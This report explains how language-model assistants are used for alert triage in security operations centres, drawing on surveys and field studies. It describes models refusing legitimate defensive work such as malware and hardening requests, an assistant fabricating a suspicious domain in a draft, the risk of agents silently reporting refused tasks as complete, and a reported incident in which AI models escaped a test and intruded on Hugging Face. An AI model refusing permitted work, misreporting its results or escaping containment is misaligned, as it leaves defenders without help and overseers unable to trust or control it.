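# Design principles for trustworthy AI assistants in security operations teams

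## How security teams handle alerts, and what an AI assistant does

A security operations team, usually called a security operations centre (SOC), watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of intrusion, investigates suspicious activity and responds to attacks. Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire an outside firm. Most of the work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection rule or a security product that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but someone has to check each one. Many teams now give part of this work to an assistant, a system built on a language model that investigates alerts by calling tools, such as a log search, and that may also propose or carry out actions. Vendors also call these assistants copilots, companions or AI analysts.

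### From detection rule to closed ticket

Logins, network connections and program starts leave records in logs across an organisation's machines. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects these logs, puts them into a common format and lets analysts search past activity. It also runs detection rules over the incoming records. Some rules look for the known signature of an attack, while others look for counts above a threshold or combinations of events that mean little individually. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does a similar job on individual laptops and servers, where it can track what each program did. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, reports that endpoint alerts trigger a response in 86% of security operations centres (SOCs), automated SIEM alerts in 78% and reports from users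 in 77%.

For example, a finance employee's laptop might send a large encrypted transfer to an unfamiliar server at 02:00. A rule that looks for large transfers at odd hours would then raise an alert. The laptop may be running a backup, or somebody may be stealing the company's files. Because the transfer is encrypted, nobody can read its contents to find out which.

The alert joins a queue, usually as a ticket in which analysts record what they find and decide. In the first examination, called triage, an analyst either dismisses the alert as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, often the most junior, do the triage. Tier 2 analysts work out what happened in the escalated cases, and tier 3 analysts handle major incidents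 and hunt for intruders that no rule has caught. Teams are often too small to divide the work this neatly. The SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which has opened its records to researchers, has nine members, so one person may well do several of these jobs.

In an investigation, analysts work out how far the intrusion extends, including which account the intruder used, which other machines that account reached, and what data left the network. Containment limits the damage, for instance by cutting the laptop off from the network or disabling the employee's account. A team may contain before investigating if waiting looks more dangerous than isolating a laptop by mistake. The team then removes the intruder and restores the affected systems. For responses they repeat often, many teams write a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps, and run it in SOAR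 (security orchestration, automation and response) software. The case ends when an analyst writes up the evidence and the verdict and closes the ticket. For most alerts, this happens at the end of triage, without investigation or containment.

### What an analyst would look up

The laptop alert gives a time, an address and a volume of data. To decide what these mean, an analyst would go through several systems:

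- The address records, to find which machine held that network address at 02:00, and the device register, to find who owns it.
- Reputation services and registration records for the server. Even on an encrypted connection the name of the destination is often visible, and it may belong to a backup company.
- The EDR record of the program that opened the connection, including when somebody installed it and which files it read beforehand.
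- The SIEM's history of the laptop. A transfer of the same size every night looks different from one that has never happened before.
- Other machines in the finance department, in case they contact the same server.
- The employee's account: failed passwords, a login from a new place, or a change to its permissions in the hours before the transfer.
- Change records or a colleague in the IT department, to learn whether the company has just introduced new backup software.

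Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One was a SOC manager whose language model kept marking the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night matched the pattern of data theft and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

### Why most alerts are harmless, and why both errors cost

A detection rule describes a pattern, and legitimate work produces many of the same patterns as an attack. Researchers call an alert a benign trigger when the rule matches correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation, as when a nightly backup sets off a rule meant to catch data theft. The rule is working as designed, so there is no fault to repair, and narrowing it to exclude backups may also cause it to miss real theft.

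The best measurement of how many alerts reflect real attacks comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, which analysed 115 million network alerts that the NCSA's SOC recorded between April 2018 and July 2022. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attack attempts, and only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and leave out endpoint alerts, so they do not carry over directly to a bank. More recently, the security vendor Arctic Wolf classed 71% of the alerts its customers received between May 2024 and April 2025 as false alarms, SC Media reported. That figure covers more than 10,000 customer environments. Routine events, such as a login from an unusual place or a changed firewall rule,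 caused many of the false alarms.

Because real attacks are rare, triage is harder than a tool's accuracy would suggest. Suppose a team receives 50,000 alerts a day, of which five (0.01%) belong to real attacks, and an automated checker flags 99% of the attack alerts and 1% of the rest. It will flag about five real alerts and 500 harmless ones, so only about one flagged alert in a hundred will belong to an attack. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) treat it as a main cause of analysts' fatigue in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since a checker that dismissed every alert in this queue would be right 99.99% of the time but miss every attack.

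A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity treated as an attack. Each one takes an analyst's time, and if the response includes containment, someone also loses the use of a working laptop. The indirect harm is probably greater. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts facing a steady stream of worthless alerts suppress whole categories, skim by severity and rely on the scores their tools assign, which leaves gaps that a careful attacker can use.

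A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack whose alert somebody dismisses. The dismissal is harmful because it can be final. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review. If the finance laptop was sending stolen files, dismissing its alert at 02:20 lets the thief continue. The standard example is the breach of the American retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts and the SOC did not act on them in time. Intruders can stay for long periods. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites IBM's estimate of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

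In November 2021 an attacker found a misconfigured database server at the NCSA at 03:42 and was downloading files to it two minutes later. The attacker then used the server to scan 250 outside machines and try 1,069 logins on them, and each login attempt raised its own alert. The analysts cut off access to the server, confirmed that a downloaded file was malicious, suspended related servers and later examined a copy of the machine. Because a single incident like this can raise more than a thousand alerts, analysts try to group related alerts before judging them. No assistant can find an attack by triaging alerts if the alerts don't reveal it. Of the 11 successful attacks in the period that Yang and colleagues studied, the network alerts could not have revealed four.

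### How an assistant works

The language model in an assistant only reads and writes text. Ordinary software gives it the alert, a list of available tools and instructions. The model replies with a request, for example to look up which machine held a certain IP address at 02:00. The software runs that search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. This repeats until the model writes a conclusion or reaches a limit on time or the number of searches. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting".

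Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built such an assistant while two of them worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months. Before that, analysts copied values from one browser tab to the next and waited, and spent only a small part of their time on judgement. The analyst checks a reputation service to see whether an outside address is suspect, then uses the SIEM to find which internal address contacted it. The address records identify the device, and the device register identifies its owner. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the work suits a loop. The assistant could call only a fixed set of read-only functions. At the end it drafted a report in the team's format, with the evidence attached for an analyst to check, and the analyst made the decision.

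In the laptop case, the loop might begin with a check on the server. If the name belongs to a well-known backup company, the model might next request the laptop's transfers over the past month to see whether this one fits a schedule. If the server was registered three days ago, the model would instead request details of the program that made the connection and the employee's recent logins. Either way, the assistant can learn only what its tools return. Tsegai and colleagues gave their test systems a list of machines and four kinds of SIEM query: fetch alerts by rule, machine and time; search events for an address or user name; count alerts over a period; and look for spikes or rare combinations. With these tools, an assistant could establish that the laptop had behaved oddly, but it could not ask the IT department about new backup software.

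A chatbot uses the same kind of model differently. The analyst pastes in a log entry or a puzzling command, the model explains it in one reply, and the analyst runs any searches the reply suggests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system that produces a single response to a prompt from one that plans, calls tools and revises its plan. The difference lies in the software around the model, and one product may offer both. It matters for errors because an analyst using a chatbot has chosen every search and seen every result, whereas an assistant may have made a mistake at its second step and based the rest of the investigation on it.

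A playbook differs in that people decide its steps in advance, and the software runs them in the same order every time. For the laptop alert, it might check the server's reputation, fetch the owner's name and open a ticket. It will not investigate why the backup program appeared on the machine only yesterday unless someone wrote in that step. Tsegai and colleagues find the same limit in older automated analysis, which may use plenty of context but does not choose what else to collect when the evidence is insufficient.

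A fixed procedure has the advantage that a team can test it once and know what it will do. Since 2020, the NCSA's SOC has blocked the addresses behind some of its alerts with no person involved. A language model may investigate the same alert differently a second time. One practitioner whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed objected to using a language model to generate alerts at all, because "you cannot roll the dice". A team can easily combine the two approaches by letting the model choose what to look up and having a playbook carry out any response. How much the assistant may decide without a person is a separate choice.

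### What teams use assistants for in 2026

In Crowley's survey of 444 people in monitoring and security operations, 79% said that they use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The question covered older machine-learning products as well as language models, so the share using assistants of the kind described here is at most 79%, and probably well below that.

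Interviews are more informative about the tasks themselves. Thurner and colleagues spoke to people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and collected 15 uses, separating those someone had tried from those people had only imagined. They found that writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (published information about attackers and their methods) were both valuable and feasible. One security engineer was testing automated report text when interviewed and later told the researchers that it had gone into production. Practitioners also used models to turn plain questions into SIEM queries, explain logs from unfamiliar equipment, draft detection rules and train new staff. Results were mixed for the queries and rules. One team ran a model on more than 300 emails that its spam filter had missed and was pleasantly surprised by the results.

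Opinions on using language models for triage are less settled. An analyst who had tried it found the models too generic for his customers' systems, and most interviewees preferred help with triage to full automation. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed a model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The sample was mostly Western European, and people interested in language models were more likely to volunteer, so enthusiasm may be lower elsewhere.

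Records of actual use are consistent with the interviews. In a study summarised by Banstola and colleagues, Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical data and wording their reports, and they made the decisions themselves. At the university SOC, six experienced analysts chose to run 108 real tickets through the assistant between the end of April and the end of July 2026. The assistant carried out the whole tier 1 investigation and drafted the report. *CORTEX* notes that vendors such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise investigation from start to finish and large gains in speed, but Banstola and colleagues found little documentation beyond marketing material on how such products operate.

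## What makes an assistant trustworthy and useful

An assistant can be popular or fast without being trustworthy or reducing anyone's work. The university SOC's assistant was popular enough that analysts chose to run real tickets through it, and vendors market similar products as fast.

### Four properties that can come apart

An assistant is accurate if it usually gets its findings and verdicts right, and trusted if its users act on its output. It is trustworthy if users have good reason to act on its output, because they know roughly how reliable it is at each task and can recognise its mistakes. It is useful if it lets the team do more or better work than it could alone. An assistant can have any one of these properties without the other three.

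| Property | A case where the other three are missing |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The checker described earlier, which dismisses every alert, is right 99.99% of the time, but no team would rely on it or gain anything from it. |
| Trusted | An assistant writes confident reports that are often wrong. Analysts file them because they read like a senior colleague's work, and later spend days undoing the mistakes. |
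| Trustworthy | An assistant misjudges four alerts in ten, but it labels its verdicts as guesses and attaches every record it used. Analysts know how far they could rely on it. They don't bother, because checking a draft takes longer than doing the ticket by hand. |
| Useful | A chatbot lists ten possible causes of the finance laptop's 02:00 transfer, with no evidence for any. Nine are wrong and the analyst believes none of them, but the tenth is a backup product she had not thought of, and looking into it saves her an hour. |

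John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, gives the standard account of how trust should relate to reliability. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people either accept output they should have checked or leave a good system unused. On this account, designers should help analysts trust an assistant as much as its abilities warrant, and persuading them to trust an unreliable assistant more makes things worse.

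Lee and See add that trust in each part of a system should match how reliable that part is. An assistant may nearly always be right about who owns a laptop but be right much less often about whether a data transfer from it is theft. An analyst who trusts both answers equally will probably check the owner too carefully and the theft verdict not carefully enough.

### The cost of checking

Suppose an analyst needs M minutes to handle a ticket by hand and c minutes to check a draft from the assistant, and rejects a share r of the drafts. Every draft costs c minutes. A rejected draft costs another M, because the analyst then has to do the ticket from the beginning. The average ticket takes c + rM minutes, so the assistant saves time only if

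c + rM < M.

If a task takes 15 minutes by hand and analysts reject 10% of the assistant's drafts, redoing the rejected ones adds an average of 1.5 minutes per ticket. If checking a draft takes 4 minutes, the average ticket takes 5.5 minutes, a saving of 9.5. If checking takes 14 minutes, the average ticket takes 15.5 minutes, which is slower than working without the assistant. The assistant saves time only when checking takes less than 13.5 minutes, or less than 7.5 if analysts reject half the drafts.

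Checking an assistant's draft can easily take 14 minutes. An analyst who doubts a sentence such as "the reputation service lists this address as clean" has to open the service and repeat the search, and if she does that for every sentence, she has redone the investigation. Better accuracy would save her little time. If checking takes 14 minutes, an assistant whose drafts were never rejected would reduce the total time from 15.5 minutes to 14, while a format she could check in 4 minutes would reduce it to 5.5.

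The calculation leaves out several things. The drafts an analyst rejects may belong to the harder tickets, which take longer than average by hand. The assistant also takes time to run, though the analyst can work on something else meanwhile. The most serious omission is the harm from errors that get past the check. An analyst who files every draft unread spends no time checking and looks very efficient, but can let an attack through. Comparing times therefore only makes sense if the checking is equally careful throughout. Ndichu and colleagues describe rigorous cost-benefit evidence on language models in SOCs as still limited.

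### Testing a companion in a university SOC

The study by Banstola and colleagues has the most detailed record of what analysts did with an assistant's drafts. It took place at a university SOC with two full-time analysts and 10 to 20 students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers first used their assistant, the Companion, on their own tickets. For the last four months of the 14-month study, they opened it to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced enough to notice its mistakes. The Companion ran on a single machine inside the SOC so that no host names or identities left the network, and it mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model. Its tools were read-only, so a bad run could waste an investigation but not change any system.

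Six analysts brought 108 tickets to the Companion. For each ticket, two researchers compared the Companion's draft with the report the analyst eventually filed, and recorded whether and how the text, the verdict and the recommended action had changed.

Analysts used the draft's text, in whole or in part, on 98 tickets (91%), and 35 drafts went into the report word for word. Analysts agreed with the draft's verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). They rejected 10 drafts completely (9%), which is close to the rate in the worked example.

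On the other 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action and filed the report with no action. They still reused nearly as much of the text on these tickets as on the rest, so they seem to have accepted the investigation and made the decision themselves. The 69% figure for recommendations overstates agreement, because in 38 drafts the Companion had called the alert benign and there was no action to delete. Among the remaining 70, where it had called the alert uncertain or malicious, analysts kept 36 recommendations, or about half.

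#### What the screenshots changed

The first version of the Companion reported the result of each lookup as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query. In their own reports, the analysts always attached screenshots of the pages they had consulted, so the researchers changed the tools to also open the service's page in a browser during each lookup and add a screenshot of it to the draft. The model could not fabricate these screenshots because it could only produce text, and the tool captured the images.

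The first ticket with screenshots dates from 28 May. In the four weeks before that, analysts used the Companion on only three tickets. In the last four weeks of tracking, they used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. They kept all the screenshots on 78 of the 105 later tickets and some of them on another 17. The median similarity between filed reports and their drafts rose from 50% before the change to 96.7% after it. A report written from scratch would score about 50%, since two reports on the same alert share addresses and names.

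The screenshots reduced c in the calculation, because analysts could now confirm a result at a glance. They probably also reduced r, since analysts had been rejecting text that was correct but hard to verify. The Companion ran the same lookups as before. But three tickets are too few for a comparison, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge, and the analysts were also becoming more familiar with the tool. The analysts' stated objection to the text and the timing of the change both support the researchers' explanation, but measuring the size of the effect would require a controlled trial.

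#### Prompts that the analysts wrote

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of the lookups, when to drop a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. Some analysts check every outside address first, while others identify the machine and stop early if the traffic has an ordinary explanation. The median match between draft and report was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that ran under an analyst's own prompt, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that ran under the original default.

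The researchers later added a revised default that changed the layout but not the investigation, and the 15 tickets that used it reached 94.2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from presentation. Analysts who write a prompt are probably also the most willing to use the result. A draft that more closely matches an analyst's habits will need fewer edits whether or not it is correct.

#### The errors

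The Companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, all of which the Companion labeled malicious and the analyst labeled benign. The researchers consider one a clear error by the Companion and the other six arguable. In four of the six, for example, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

The Companion made up a finding in one draft. The alert concerned a pattern in domain names, and the draft listed a specific domain of that pattern as suspicious, although the domain appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup result. The sentence looked exactly like the genuine findings around it, and the analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the domain had come from. This error was harder to see than the Companion's two incorrect tool calls, which both returned visible error messages. People found one fabrication in 108 tickets, but the true number may be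 higher.

#### How much time it saved

No system recorded how long manual tickets took, so the researchers asked the analysts to estimate it before they started using the Companion. Three analysts closed enough tickets to compare.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median minutes with the Companion | Own estimate of manual minutes | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 | about half |
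| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | about 15, up to 60 for an unfamiliar ticket | about 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 10 minutes a ticket |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30–50% from these figures. The times with the Companion include interruptions and ends of shifts, so the actual effort was lower than the table suggests. The manual times are guesses from memory, and people may well remember tedious work as longer than it was. The two sets of figures agree reasonably well for A2 and A3, but for A5 they show a saving only if most of the 19 tickets were complex. A2 also said the time saved went into examining tickets more deeply, a benefit that closing times cannot measure.

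#### How far the results reach

Analysts chose which tickets to bring, so they may have left out the ones they expected the Companion to handle badly. Three people supplied 100 of the 108 tickets, all at one university. The researchers who judged the results had also built the tool and worked alongside its users, although they based most of their measures on logs and filed reports.

The largest gap is that nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to see who was right. The analysts had read the Companion's draft before they decided, so their agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. If the Companion had called an attack harmless and the analyst had agreed, the ticket would have counted as a success for the text, the verdict and the recommendation. The study is good evidence that experienced analysts will use drafts they can check quickly, and fair evidence that this saves them time,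 but a team cannot use it to estimate how many attacks such an assistant would miss.

The SOC's management had also not formally approved the Companion, and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers suggest that this made the analysts more careful. Over-reliance could become a larger problem with official approval or less experienced staff.

### Evidence and explanation

An explanation is the model's account of why it reached a conclusion. Evidence is a record from another system, such as a log entry or an address register, that a person can inspect without relying on the model. Explanations are easy to mistake for evidence because language models write them fluently whether or not the conclusion is right.

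The Companion made one clear but understandable error in the conflicting verdicts. A Windows machine had contacted a public service that tells visitors their IP address. A detection rule flagged the connection because some password-stealing malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a known sample of that malware as background reading. The Companion's draft treated the sample as though it were on the machine, naming the malware and explaining how the traffic matched its behaviour. The same draft reported that no matching program activity had been found on the machine, which should have kept the Companion from drawing that conclusion.

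The case also shows a limit of screenshots. The Companion had looked up the sample in VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts on files, and got a real result. A genuine screenshot of that result would still prove nothing about the machine. An analyst therefore has to check both that a record exists and that it concerns the machine, account and time in question. Placing each record next to the claim it supports probably helps, since an analyst who finds all the screenshots at the end of the draft has to match them to the claims.

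*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of explanation tools in SOCs, and their results are not very encouraging. Nyre-Yu and colleagues followed an explainable-AI tool in actual use and found that analysts used it little and became no more accurate. Rastogi and colleagues found that general-purpose explanation techniques often fail analysts who are short of time and need something brief that they can act on. The practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted context that would help them verify a result. Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied only one tool, so their result does not show that every explanation is useless, but none of these studies found that explanations made analysts more accurate.

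Summaries carry a similar risk. Kramer and colleagues tested language-model summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Analysts who wrote summaries with the model could save effort and produce more readable text. A reader can check a wrong statement against the log, but an omission is harder to catch because the reader must already know what should be there.

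A record of an assistant's steps is part evidence and part explanation. The Companion's interface displayed every tool call and the raw response, so an analyst could trace a claim to the query behind it. This log is evidence of what the assistant looked up because ordinary software, rather than the model, writes it. The model's comments between calls about its reasoning are explanation. When asked what would increase their trust, A3 wanted to see how the Companion had reached its conclusion, and a log of calls shows most of that.

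#### Stated confidence

A model can also give a confidence level with each verdict. This helps only if the confidence levels are calibrated, so that about 90% of the verdicts marked as 90% certain are right. An analyst could then spend more time checking the less certain verdicts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people looked for phishing emails and network intrusions, first alone and then with a language model. The paper warns that badly calibrated confidence can lead people to rely on the model too much or to miss chances to correct it.

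Evidence from working SOCs is thin. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign, often because they knew something about the university that the Companion could not have learned from any tool. When only the Companion or only the analyst was uncertain, the median match between draft and report was 96.4%, nearly as high as when their verdicts agreed (97.4%) and well above the 67.9% when they conflicted outright. On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing. The analyst may well have resolved the uncertainty, but a colleague who reads the closed ticket later will not know it existed.

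One analyst who worked with Hahn and colleagues suggested a tool that would give the probability of an alert being a false alarm. To test whether such probabilities are accurate, a team would need the true outcomes of many past alerts, including the ones it had dismissed. Without that test, the probability is another unsupported claim in the model's output, and its precision may make it more persuasive.

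### How analysts at two companies used language models

Thurner and colleagues list six earlier studies of practitioners and AI in SOCs. Only two concern generative AI, and each took place in a single organisation.

#### Building tools with the analysts

Hahn and colleagues placed two doctoral researchers in a multinational company's SOC for six months in 2025. Eighteen people took part, including analysts, the SOC's director and members of neighbouring teams, and all contact was remote. Together they developed three tools. One drafted reports on the root causes of incidents, another wrote SIEM queries, and the third looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the company's security software.

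The first query builder failed. The researchers had given it examples from the security vendor's website and only one of their own, and it wrote poor queries for tasks unlike that one. It also could not take in an alert's details, so it filled the fields with generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They had similar trouble with the vendor's own AI query builder, which could not access important parts of the company's logs.

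The researchers added a separate box for log entries and asked analysts for queries from real investigations. The queries came in slowly because collecting them was extra work for busy analysts, and eventually the SOC director told the analysts to contribute. After that, analysts reported using the tool more often. For the root-cause tool, the researchers instructed the model to reuse concrete details from the incident record and to write "Not available in provided data" for missing facts. Analysts can see a gap when it is labeled, so the label is much safer than a plausible guess.

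The researchers noticed that analysts checked three things before making an output part of their routine: whether they could quickly inspect it and compare it with what they expected, whether similar inputs produced similar answers, and whether the output saved more effort than verifying it took. The third check is the cost-of-checking condition in practice. Even output that passed all three usually served as a starting point for further work.

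Analysts said the tools saved time, and one recent recruit began every investigation with the root-cause tool. These gains are all self-reported, with no timings, accuracy measurements or comparison group. Two of the researchers, Daniel Lende and Xinming Ou, also worked on the university study, so the two projects are less independent than their different settings suggest. Both teams built tools to suit the people who then assessed them, so a ready-made product might be less well received in a SOC.

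#### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

The larger study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), examined 3,090 queries that analysts at eSentire, a firm that monitors its customers' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts used a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had adapted to their work. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

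In 31% of the queries, analysts asked the assistant to explain or write commands, often with the question "what does this do?" Another 22% involved writing and editing text, and 11% involved code and search patterns. Most exchanges were short. About 41% of the interactions were single questions, and more than half of the 532 longer conversations had only two questions. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 early the next year, but it varied widely between analysts. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-use group.

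Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and interpretation to recommendations. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that carried out the study with eSentire, reached the same conclusion. The figure is consistent with the university study, where analysts were more likely to keep the Companion's findings than its decisions.

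But the tool may explain part of the result. GPT-4 could explain a command from general knowledge, but it could not check whether the machine's owner had a reason to run it. Analysts who knew this had little reason to ask for a verdict. Nobody offered them a choice between evidence and recommendations, so the 4% reflects only what they asked of one limited chatbot. They might ask more of an assistant that can search the logs.

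The study also did not measure speed or accuracy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether decisions improved, and that novelty may account for some of the use. In a follow-up, CSIRO plans to use two years of data and ask analysts about their experience.

Thirteen analysts stopped using the assistant within two months. Nine of them showed no sign of frustration and may simply have finished trying it out. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another immediately after the model refused a request.

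### When the model refuses

Developers train language models to refuse requests that would help an attacker. Security analysts often need to make requests that look the same, because they have to understand malicious code and an intruder's commands. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how refusal policies can block legitimate defenders and let through attackers who disguise their purpose.

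#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest documented case of a refusal hindering defenders dates from July 2026 and followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its team tried to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team started with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

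The Hugging Face team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to work out the sequence of events and identify the passwords and keys the intruder had touched. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. OpenAI later confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own models that had escaped from a test. It also confirmed that Hugging Face was already doing this forensic work with open models when the two companies made contact.

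It is unclear how much the refusals harmed the response. In *The safety penalty*, a commentary for the security vendor Cisco, Bianco (2026) writes that changing models delayed it. Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay and reports that the whole analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that in an active incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", though he has an interest in the argument because his company's business depends on open models. Few other SOCs could replace a model in the middle of an incident, so the same refusals might have harmed them more.

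#### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open model Llama 3.3. Refusal rates varied even more by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points) and 34.3% of those about malware, but none about log analysis.

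Wording also affected how often models refused. They refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts without them. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students stated that they had permission, against 11.6% of prompts without that statement. When the researchers removed the statement from those prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, though some of the fall could be chance, since a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers who pretend to be researchers.

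These percentages are a poor guide to current products. The models date from 2024, and the users were students under pressure. The researchers also identified refusals by matching patterns in the text and counted vague, generic answers as refusals. Developers may have reduced the problem since or made it worse, and Bianco argues that the newest models have tighter restrictions. The Hugging Face case at least shows that the problem still existed in July 2026.

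The estimate of checking time can also include refusals. If the model refuses at once and the analyst does the ticket by hand, a 10% refusal rate raises the average in the example with 4 minutes of checking from 5.5 minutes to about 6.5. At the 34.3% rate that Campbell and colleagues found for malware, the average would be about 8.8 minutes. The assistant still saves time on average, and a team that uses it mainly to read logs might hardly notice the refusals. They do the most harm in serious incidents, where the material looks most dangerous and the team has the least time to spare.

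Bianco advises teams to track how often their models refuse tasks and to keep a second model for those tasks. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run on the team's own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A team can test for refusals in advance by giving its assistant the malicious files and commands from an old case.

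Refusals may be harder to notice when an assistant investigates on its own. A chatbot user sees the refusal and can rephrase the question. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated system might fail silently and report the task as complete, though they did not test this. If an assistant refuses to analyze malware and says so in its draft report, the analyst knows to do that step by hand. Otherwise, the analyst may close the ticket believing that someone has examined the file.

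## Understanding the context of an alert

Context is the set of facts outside an alert that determine what the alert means. Some of these facts are in systems that an assistant can search, but only analysts know the others.

### Six kinds of context

Each kind of context could change the verdict on the finance laptop's transfer at 02:00 in either direction.

| Kind of context | A fact that points to a harmless transfer | A fact that points to theft |
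|---|---|---|
| Surrounding activity | A backup program opened the connection after reading its usual folders | The employee's account logged in from a new country an hour earlier |
| Machine and owner | The laptop belongs to a payroll clerk, and the company backs up payroll files | The laptop belongs to someone who left the company last week |
| Business process | The IT department moved finance to a new backup supplier on Monday | The company backs up its servers but never its laptops |
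| What is normal locally | A transfer of about this size leaves the laptop every night | The laptop has sent nothing at night for three months |
| Past decisions on similar alerts | An analyst closed the same alert last week after checking with IT | An analyst traced a theft to the same server last month |
| Knowledge nobody has written down | A colleague remembers that finance sends its accounts to the auditors at the end of each quarter | A colleague remembers that the laptop has been in the repair room since Friday |

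A single fact rarely shows whether an alert is a real threat. If a laptop has sent data out every night for a month, it may be running a backup, or an attacker may have gained access a month ago. If the IT department confirms that it installed the program and chose the server, the same history becomes good evidence of a backup. Business processes are usually more useful to the analyst than history or past decisions, because they show what the company intended and not just what is common.

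The SIEM, the EDR system and the device register hold most of the facts about surrounding activity, machines and owners. Information about business processes is in change records, contracts and calendars, which few SOC tools can access. Unwritten knowledge is in no system, and asking analysts to write it down may only partly help. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *REFINE*, a paper on automated triage, that analysts cannot fully put their expertise into words, that different analysts hold different pieces of it, and that it changes as the business does.

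### How an assistant obtains context

The most direct source is a live query, which searches the SIEM, the EDR system or a reputation service during the investigation. The result is current, but it covers only what the organisation logs. If someone removed the EDR software from the laptop last month, no search will show which program opened the connection. A badly chosen query can also miss existing records. One analyst at the university SOC worked out that the Companion had found nothing in Microsoft Defender, a security product, because it had searched only one type of log.

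Asset and identity lookups find which machine held an address and who uses that machine. They typically fail by returning the wrong machine or person. Networks reassign addresses, so an assistant that looks up the laptop's address at 09:00 may find a different machine from the one that held it at 02:00. The device register may also still list the previous owner. After either error, every later search concerns the wrong laptop or employee. On 12 of the 108 tickets in the university study, the Companion's tools failed to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and analysts supplied the missing detail by hand.

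Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of a missing device inventory in a simulated company with 200 employees and 343 devices. Without the inventory, the software that combines weak signals into alerts raised 64% more false alarms. It could no longer connect an employee's account with her laptop, so it treated them as unrelated, each with half the evidence.

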